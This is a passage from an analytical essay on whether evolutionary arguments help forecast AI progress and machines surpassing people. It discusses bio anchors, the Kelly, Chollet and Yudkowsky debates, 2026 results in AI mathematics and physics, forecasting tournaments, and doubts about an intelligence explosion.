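Cotra's estimate is a total number of operations, while Shulman and Bostrom's figures are operations per second. A year has about 3 × 10⁷ seconds, so a one-year run at 10³⁴ operations per second takes about 3 × 10⁴¹ operations, close to Cotra's total. Shulman and Bostrom's printed figure of 10³¹ would have given only 3 × 10³⁸. The agreement suggests the arithmetic is right, but both estimates assume that simulating the neurons is enough.

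Sempere objects that the neurons also need an environment to respond to. A program that learns Go needs a simulated board, and simulated animals would need a simulated world. That world could take as little computation as the video game Minecraft, which he thinks needs about 500 billion operations per second, or as much as a whole planet with weather. One commenter replied that the animals might only need to play fairly simple games for an enormously long time. Nobody knows how rich a world has to be for intelligence to evolve in it, so the computation needed to simulate one is as uncertain as the computation that could be saved.

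In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt instead estimated upper limits for the total from the energy that Earth has received from the sun. They calculated how much computation this energy could have powered if all of it had been used as efficiently as a human body or brain uses energy. The resulting limits, 2 × 10⁴⁰ and 6 × 10⁴⁰ operations, are slightly below Cotra's estimate, which is good agreement for numbers this uncertain.

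Cotra gave the evolution anchor a weight of only 10 per cent, and her overall forecast centred on the 2050s, which now looks much too late. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published by Astral Codex Ten in February 2026, attributes the error mainly to her underestimating how quickly researchers would find more efficient ways to train models, rather than to the biological comparisons. She predicted spending and chip prices fairly well, but she expected training efficiency to improve by about 30 per cent a year and it improved by about 200 per cent. With this and some smaller errors, the effective computing power available for training grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the predicted 3.6-fold, a gap that compounds to more than 200-fold over five years (10.7⁵ ÷ 3.6⁵ ≈ 230). Corrected for this, the forecast from a later version of her model is human-level AI at about 2030.

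*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* is more critical, arguing that Cotra got the hardest part, the computing power needed, seriously wrong. It is hard to judge who is right because the anchors were so far apart that one of them was likely to be roughly correct. The evolution anchor had little influence. The largest models of 2020 took about 10²³ operations to train, 18 orders of magnitude less than the anchor's 10⁴¹. Even with 10.7-fold growth a year, closing that gap would take more than 17 years.

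Cotra's later forecasts have missed in both directions. In January 2026 she reported on the blog Planned Obsolescence that she had expected too much progress on most benchmarks in 2025. In the same post, she gave AI about a 20 per cent chance of writing a paper good enough for a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal by the end of 2026. By August, she wrote in *hurtling through 2026* (2026) on the same blog, AI had settled more than a dozen open questions, and she considered that forecast beaten in spirit. She estimated that progress across the tasks she had chosen was 30 to 50 per cent faster than she had expected.

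### What is left of the argument

Developers made these systems by training them on data, so they didn't need to rerun evolution, the method that the argument from evolutionary algorithms was about. If the computing power used for the largest models has grown about 3.6-fold a year since 2020, as Astral Codex Ten reports, the largest training runs of 2026 take about 2 × 10²⁶ operations. Cotra's figure for evolution is several hundred trillion times larger. A rerun might still work, but it would take too much computing power for anyone to try.

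The argument from problem difficulty has held up better, since engineers have built machines that reason. But their success doesn't show that intelligence was easy to evolve, because language models learned from human writing, which exists only because intelligence had already evolved. Even if ours were the only planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ where intelligence evolved, engineers here could still train models on that writing.

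This also means the selection effect threatens Moravec's conclusion less than it seemed to. It undermines the claim that intelligence evolved easily, but engineers never had to start where evolution did. A machine that became generally intelligent without learning anything from people would be much better evidence that designs for intelligence are easy to find.

The progress of language models provides a little evidence against Hard Intelligence, the view that workable designs are rare and that no smooth path of small improvements leads to them. Models have improved fairly smoothly as developers added computing power and made training more efficient. This suggests that such a path exists, at least for a learner that has a library of human writing to start from.

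The evolutionary argument is no longer needed for abilities machines already have, because a working machine is better evidence than an analogy with birds. It is still useful for abilities they lack. In August, Cotra thought AI was still far from being able to organise a 100-guest wedding by itself, because it wasn't reliable enough and lacked judgment. People organise weddings with brains that run on 20 watts, so some physical system can do it, though this doesn't show when a machine will.

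The argument is stronger for skills that observers did not need in order to exist. We would be here even if no squirrel had ever jumped from branch to branch, so the selection effect gives us no reason to think their agility was a fluke. Agile climbers and jumpers have also evolved many times, among monkeys, cats, lizards and tree frogs. This is good evidence that agility is not extraordinarily hard to produce, even though robots still have a lot of trouble with it.

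## Does an evolutionary view count for or against machines surpassing people?

Some writers think the way human intelligence evolved makes it unlikely that an intelligent machine would be no cleverer than the engineers who built it. Others think it shows that "cleverer than people" has no clear meaning. They disagree partly because they have different claims in mind: that a machine could do better than people at one task, that it could do better than the best people and the best groups of people at nearly all intellectual tasks, or that its abilities could keep growing without limit. A machine would have to meet the second description to surpass human intelligence.

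Pocket calculators showed decades ago that machines can surpass people at some tasks. Evolution is relevant here only if it helps explain which tasks machines can do better, and by how much.

### Tasks that selection did not prepare people for

The argument from specialisation has three premises:

1. Natural selection shaped the human mind for a limited range of tasks.
2. If selection didn't shape a mind for a task, it is probably possible to do that task much better.
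3. Many intellectual tasks that people now care about lie outside the human range.

So machines could probably do much better than people at many intellectual tasks. Premise 1 is hardly in dispute, since even LeCun and Hassabis disagreed only about how narrow the human range is.

Premise 2 depends on how selection works. Selection improves an ability only while the improvement leads to more surviving offspring. Suppose hunters who can follow ten steps of reasoning find wounded animals no more often than hunters who can follow three. Selection will then favour the ability to follow three steps, but not ten. If selection rarely favoured abstract thought for its own sake, the ability to follow a 200-step proof is a by-product that selection did not optimise. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), applies this to computer science in MIRI's *A reply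 to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He argues that selection did not specialise people for building AI, so a machine might be far better at it.

Other animals can already do some tasks that people can't. Kelly (2017) writes in *The AI Cargo Cult* that a squirrel can remember the exact locations of several thousand acorns for years.

The argument gives no reason to think people are near the upper limit of mathematical ability, but it can't show how far below that limit they are, because a by-product can be excellent by luck. Bone, for example, is very white, although its colour never helped anyone's ancestors. The argument also gives no reason to expect machines to beat people at recognising faces or judging a friend's mood, because selection probably acted on those abilities.

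### The first species past a threshold

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that people are probably the least intelligent species that could start a technological civilisation. The argument from first arrival can be set out like this:

1. Our ancestors became more intelligent gradually.
2. Civilisation became possible when they reached a certain level of intelligence.
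3. Civilisation then developed too fast for selection to raise intelligence much further.

If all three are true, people are only slightly above the minimum for building a civilisation.

A rough calculation supports premise 3. Farming began about 10,000 years ago, or 400 generations of 25 years. A new gene variant that increased reproduction by 1 per cent would have become about 54 times as common in that time (1.01⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 54). If one person in 10,000 carried it at the start, only about one in 190 would carry it now. Selection can act faster on many variants that are already common, but Akbari and colleagues found that genetic scores for test performance rose by less than one standard deviation in 10,000 years. Even if ability rose with the scores, the gain would be tiny compared with the difference between people and apes.

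Premise 2 is weaker. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years but has farmed for only the last 10,000, so intelligence may not have been the last thing missing. A stable climate, a larger population or a few key inventions may have come later. In that case, people could have been well above the necessary level of intelligence long before they built cities. *Limits to Learning*, an essay based on Joseph Henrich's work, also says that humans were simply first, but in the sense that they were the first species to build up knowledge by constantly copying one another. On that account, individual humans are hardly more intelligent than chimpanzees.

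Even a sound argument from first arrival would show only how close people are to the minimum intelligence needed for civilisation, not how far they are from the maximum. Kelly asks what evidence we have that people aren't already at the maximum. If people are close to the minimum, they can be at the maximum only if the two levels are almost the same, which would be a strange coincidence for minds in general. It would be less strange for brains, because food and childbirth limit them, but those limits don't apply to machines.

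### Does "smarter than humans" mean anything?

Kelly thinks the phrase is meaningless because intelligence is not a single quantity. He doubts that anyone could rank animals as different as a gorilla, an octopus, a parrot and a squirrel by intelligence. Each species has abilities that suit its own way of life, and all have been evolving for the same length of time. In his view, human intelligence is one more specialised kind, and machines will have other kinds.

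Kelly is right that minds often can't be ranked overall, but they can be when one is better at everything. Suppose a person scores 60 for mathematics, 50 for forecasting and 70 for planning. A machine that scores 90, 55 and 75 is better, however you weight the abilities. If the machine scored only 40 for planning, which is better would depend on the weights. So "smarter than humans" has a clear meaning in the case that matters most, a machine that does better at nearly all intellectual tasks.

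Kelly also doubts that such a machine is possible, arguing that every design involves trade-offs and that a general-purpose device can't outperform specialised ones. He points out that no single machine beats the average person at every physical task. But a machine can surpass people without outperforming every specialised machine. A calculator does sums with less computation than a language model, but the model can still be better at sums than any person, and it can run a calculator program when it needs one.

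Yudkowsky was replying to Chollet's 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. Chollet wrote that intelligence makes sense only in relation to a specific problem, and that an octopus is specialised in being an octopus, just as a human is specialised in being human. He cited the no-free-lunch theorem, which, as explained earlier, doesn't rule out a learner that does well across real-world problems.

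Yudkowsky uses coin flips to show how one learner can be more general than another. The simplest learner always gives heads a probability of 73 per cent. A better one uses Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the probability of heads after M heads and N tails as:

(M + 1) ÷ (M + N + 2)

After 7 heads in 100 flips, Laplace's rule gives 8 ÷ 102, or about 8 per cent. A person can also notice patterns in the order of the flips, which the rule ignores. After about 100 flips, the three would give the next flip roughly these probabilities of heads:

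| | Coin that lands heads 73% of the time | Coin that lands heads 7% of the time | Heads, tails, tails, repeated (heads is next) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 73% | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Laplace's rule | 73% | 8% | 34% |
| A person who looks for patterns | About 73% | About 7% | Nearly 100% |

Each learner handles every case the one above it can, and at least one more. None of them can predict a fair coin, but that doesn't affect the ranking. This is a good answer to the claim that generality is meaningless. It doesn't show that all minds can be ranked, though, because a more general mind can rarely do everything a less general one can. A person is more general than a squirrel, for example, but worse at remembering where acorns are.

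Chollet also imagined putting a newborn human brain into the body of an octopus. He doubted that it would learn to use its eight limbs or survive for more than a few days. Yudkowsky replies that this would show only that the part of the brain that controls movement is narrow. He argues that people with a console could work out how to control an octopus-like robot, as they learned to drive cars and fly aeroplanes. The comparison favours his argument a little, because engineers design cars and aeroplanes for human hands and eyes, but people's ability to design such controls is also evidence of a general ability.

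### Machines with no need to survive

In *Intelligence in humans, non-human animals, and machines*, Deery (2020) raises a different objection, based on survival. He argues that a species' survival needs shape its intelligence more than anything else does, and that they are the right standard for measuring it. Artificial systems have no such needs, so their designers would have to supply a substitute, and Deery thinks it is unclear how they could. He concludes that we cannot currently build machines that are intelligent in anything like the way animals are.

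This conclusion is about what kind of intelligence machines have. A machine could lack animal intelligence and still prove more theorems than any mathematician. A conclusion about performance would also require the premise that only a mind with survival needs can solve hard problems, which the mathematical results of 2026 show is false.

Survival is also an odd measure of these abilities. Bacteria survive very well, and until recently, understanding electrons did nothing for our species' survival. Deery may still be right that the need to survive gives animals something machines lack. An animal always has problems of its own, while today's models mostly work on problems people give them.

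### Competing with a society

The objection from culture is that critics and enthusiasts usually compare machines with individuals, when they should compare them with people collectively. No individual invented mathematics or could build a rocket alone. Jebari and Lundborg (2018), in *The intelligence explosion revisited*, distinguish intelligence, an individual's cognitive capacity, from "techne", a wider ability to solve problems with the help of things like technology. Celeste Rodriguez Louro and Jennifer Rodger, in an article republished by Nspirement, go further, calling it a category error to compare AI with individual people because human intelligence is collective.

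*Limits to Learning* turns this into an argument about how far machines can go:

1. People owe nearly all their abilities to knowledge that groups built up over many generations.
2. Groups built it up slowly, by trying things and mostly failing.
3. Machines will have to get new knowledge in the same slow way.

So no single machine could get far ahead of the society around it. The essay gives good examples for premise 1. Generations of Romans, who were no less intelligent than people today, never replaced their numerals with a system that made arithmetic easier. Einstein had Maxwell's equations, Riemann's geometry and the results of the Michelson–Morley experiment to work with, but he never thought of putting wheels on a suitcase. The essay also presents a hypothetical choice between an IQ of 200 and immediate access to every research paper of the next fifty years.

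Chollet used the same idea to argue against the importance of brains. He reasoned that if a better brain were enough, people with exceptionally high IQs would solve problems that everyone thought unsolvable and take over the world.

Yudkowsky replies that people are too alike for this to be a fair test. Suppose a complex new ability needed ten genetic parts, and half the population carried each one. Only one person in 1,024 (2¹⁰) would have all ten, which is too few for selection to favour the parts strongly. Complex abilities therefore spread through a species only when nearly everyone has the parts, and even a genius has much the same brain design as everyone else. We can't infer the limits of other designs from the range of human ability, just as we couldn't infer from the cleverest chimpanzee that no human would walk on the Moon.

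He also describes a chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people, who coordinated their moves in an online forum under the guidance of four chess masters. People share ideas slowly, so a thousand brains are not a thousand times as good as one. But Kasparov had learned from the same chess culture as his opponents, so the game shows only that a large crowd adds little to what an expert has already learned, not that the expert could have done without the culture.

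The objection from culture is right that a machine would not have surpassed human intelligence if it beat every individual but lost to a well-organised laboratory. Premise 1 is less of an obstacle than it seems, however, because much of human culture exists as text that machines can read. Machines can also work in groups. By late 2026 developers were running teams of thousands of AI agents, contrary to Rodriguez Louro and Rodger's claim that AI systems process information in isolation.

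The argument depends mainly on premise 3. *Limits to Learning* accepts that this premise fails for Go, where the program AlphaGo Zero surpassed centuries of human play in a few days by playing against itself. The essay argues that Go is a special case because the real world doesn't provide unlimited practice. The results of 2026 show how much of a special case Go is.

### Mathematics and theoretical physics in 2026

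On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how prime numbers are distributed and was the most famous open problem in mathematics. He found the proof with Claude, Anthropic's language model. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that the proof was 17 million lines of computer code long and that independent mathematicians confirmed every step with several proof-checking programs.

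This was one of many such results. In the middle of 2025, AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind matched the world's best school students at the International Mathematical Olympiad. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that by December 2026, AI systems had solved dozens of open problems within a few months, either alone or by giving mathematicians a lot of help. djbinder thinks this is unprecedented in the history of science.

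Machines do more in mathematics than find counterexamples, which can be a matter of searching quickly through many cases. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that only 78 of the 372 results that OpenAI released in October, or 21 per cent, were counterexamples. OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems that nobody had solved before, and the model made progress on roughly 9 per cent of them.

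Machines got ahead of the whole community of mathematicians without new observations of the world, so the argument in *Limits to Learning* fails for mathematics. Chollet wrote in 2017 that mathematics was not advancing much faster than in 1920, but it clearly is now.

But the first premise of the argument holds up well. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes a trick he had used several times, which replaces one kind of geometric object with another from a distant field. He found the trick, and two recent papers that relied on it, in OpenAI's solutions to two completely different problems. The model had built on human culture by applying the trick more widely than its inventor had.

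For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked physics specialists for the hardest problems they could provide that had a definite answer nobody had published. They collected 50, in fields from fluid flow to quantum gravity. An expert in the right field could solve a typical one in about a day or less. One problem took a published calculation for a five-dimensional spacetime and asked for the result in four dimensions. An author of the original paper needed about a day to adapt it, and some of the weaker models reused the five-dimensional formulas.

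Chandra and colleagues gave the problems to five AI agents, without hints. Each agent tried them once with web access and once without. Most problems had a time limit of eight hours.

| Model | Solved with web access | Solved without it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

The one problem GPT-6 Astra failed was to find an equation that would produce a given curve, and no other model solved it either. GPT-6 Astra had seemed to get several more problems wrong, but when the researchers checked with the specialists, they found the mistakes were in the specialists' solutions. Its answers cost about $2.33 each.

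No group of physicists took the same test, so the researchers and contributors estimated how long an expert would need. Some specialists had also used AI while preparing their problems. Still, Chandra and colleagues believe that no physicist could attempt more than a fraction of the 50 problems. GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model, was broader than any specialist here and about as accurate, which counts against Kelly's view that a general-purpose mind must do a bit of everything and none of it very well.

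The results from mathematics and physics are what we would expect from the argument from weak selection, since our ancestors had no use for either subject. They are only modest evidence for it, because machines also have a large literature to learn from in these fields and can often check their answers.

### When the data come from the world

Kelly rejects what he calls "thinkism", the belief that progress in any field requires only more thinking. Mathematicians and theoretical physicists can make progress by thinking, but Kelly argues that even a very clever machine could not find out how cells age just by reading the existing papers. Someone would have to do experiments, which take time because cells grow at their own speed. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* similarly predicts that AI will transform the most deductive fields first, while physics will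 still depend on experiments to choose between theories.

Nothing that happened in mathematics refutes this. A machine might design better experiments and need fewer of them, but it would still have to wait for results. Waiting limits how fast machines can advance, but it limits people just as much. If a machine needs three experiments where a team of scientists needs ten, it can still do much better than the team.

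Forecasting is a useful test because it depends on facts about the world, and forecasters can't look up the answers. The forecasting platform Metaculus regularly compares a team of its ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI programs, or bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bots' average score per question against the professionals, where 0 would be a tie:

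| Season | Bots' score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer difference is far too small to show that the professionals were better. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94 per cent of the time. In February, Metaculus (2026) had projected that AI could overtake the professionals by mid-2027.

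The best individual forecasters were still human. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that an AI won a separate contest, the Metaculus Cup, for the first time in September, and that other AIs came second and fifth. But Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) warns that such tournaments are more like exhibition matches than strict tests.

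Many forecasting questions are about what other people will do, and selection prepared people to predict that if the social hypotheses about brain size are right. By the argument from weak selection, people should then hold out longer against machines in forecasting than in mathematics, as they have. But predicting an election in a distant country is very different from predicting what a neighbour will do. Machines also seem to succeed in a different way from people. Telling the Future says that AI programs have worse judgment than people about how things tend to go, and make up for it with research. A program can do work in half an hour that would take a person a week, such as reading election results in Amharic.

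The bots' developers also give them more practice by testing them on past events. They give a program only the information that was available before an event, have it make a forecast, and compare the forecast with what happened. They can then change the program's instructions and repeat the test, which no person could do without remembering the answer. This lets a machine practice on years of history in days. So premise 3 of *Limits to Learning* is partly wrong even for questions about the real world. It holds where nobody has recorded the relevant facts yet, as with the effects of a new drug.

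### Better at nearly everything

Tasks with clear answers are only part of intellectual work. Chandra and colleagues think AI agents still lack physicists' taste in problems. When asked for new questions, the agents concentrate on details that people find dull, and when they get stuck, they aren't good at switching to an easier but equally interesting problem. Chandra and colleagues say this is only their impression and that they can't quantify it. The judgment also depends partly on whose taste counts. A difference in taste is a real weakness only if the agents' questions lead to fewer discoveries.

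Levent Alpöge describes a similar division of labour in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. In his announcement, reproduced in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he says he guided the work to the right starting point and Claude then left him far behind.

Yudkowsky responded to the proof by saying that the methods behind it should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test. Understanding AI suggests that this kind of ability may not extend far beyond abstract fields like mathematics and coding, so a model might solve the hardest problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. These views are compatible, because it is hard to test a wedding plan without holding the wedding, but they differ on how much intellectual work people can make testable. The forecasting programs lend some support to Yudkowsky's view, since their developers found a way to test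 judgments about politics thousands of times.

The evolutionary arguments can't settle whether machines will surpass people. The argument from specialisation applies only to tasks outside the human range, but a machine that surpassed human intelligence would also have to do better at tasks inside it, such as persuading, teaching and negotiating. The argument from first arrival covers these tasks too, because it is about intelligence as a whole, but people could be barely clever enough to build a civilisation and still be good at the social skills their ancestors used every day.

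Even where selection strongly favored an ability, it could only produce what is possible for a brain that runs on 20 watts and fits through a pelvis at birth. With this added premise, an evolutionary view supports the claim that machines could in principle do better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. It doesn't show that anyone will build such machines or how long that would take. The record of AI research is a much better guide to those questions.

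### Better without limit

Some writers expect self-improving machines to quickly become thousands of times more intelligent than people, which would require fast and sustained growth. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, points out that at 2 per cent a year, a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years. Even if intelligence doubled every two years, it would take 20 years. Bostrom considered a model in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and approaches infinity at 18 months.

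Thorstad thinks anyone who predicts growth like this needs very strong evidence, because fast growth usually slows down. A well-known model from 1960 predicted that the world's population would become infinite by 2026. Research also tends to get harder as people use up the easy ideas. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than 40 new drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. The density of computer chips kept doubling between 1971 and 2014, but each unit of research effort became 18 times less productive over that period.

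These are good reasons to doubt unlimited growth, but they don't show that growth will stop near the human level. Yudkowsky accepts that physics sets limits but replies that a limit can be very far away, just as a supernova's heat is finite but nobody could survive it. The number of open problems that machines resolved in 2026 doesn't settle the matter, since a rapid advance over six months is compatible with both continued growth and a slowdown.

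Most of this dispute has nothing to do with evolution, but Yudkowsky offers one evolutionary argument for continued growth. Selection should stop enlarging the brain when a little more tissue no longer improves fitness overall. Human ancestors' brains kept growing for millions of years, so the size at which growth stopped helping must have kept rising. He infers that extra brain tissue became more and more useful, presumably because the brain was getting better at using it. Yudkowsky treats this kind of return on investment in thinking as the key issue in the debate in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*.

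The inference isn't secure, because brains may instead have become easier to supply with energy. Cooking, for example, lets people get more energy from the same food. And even if Yudkowsky is right about the past, a trend seen while one kind of brain tripled in size is very weak evidence about what would happen if a machine became a thousand times more powerful.
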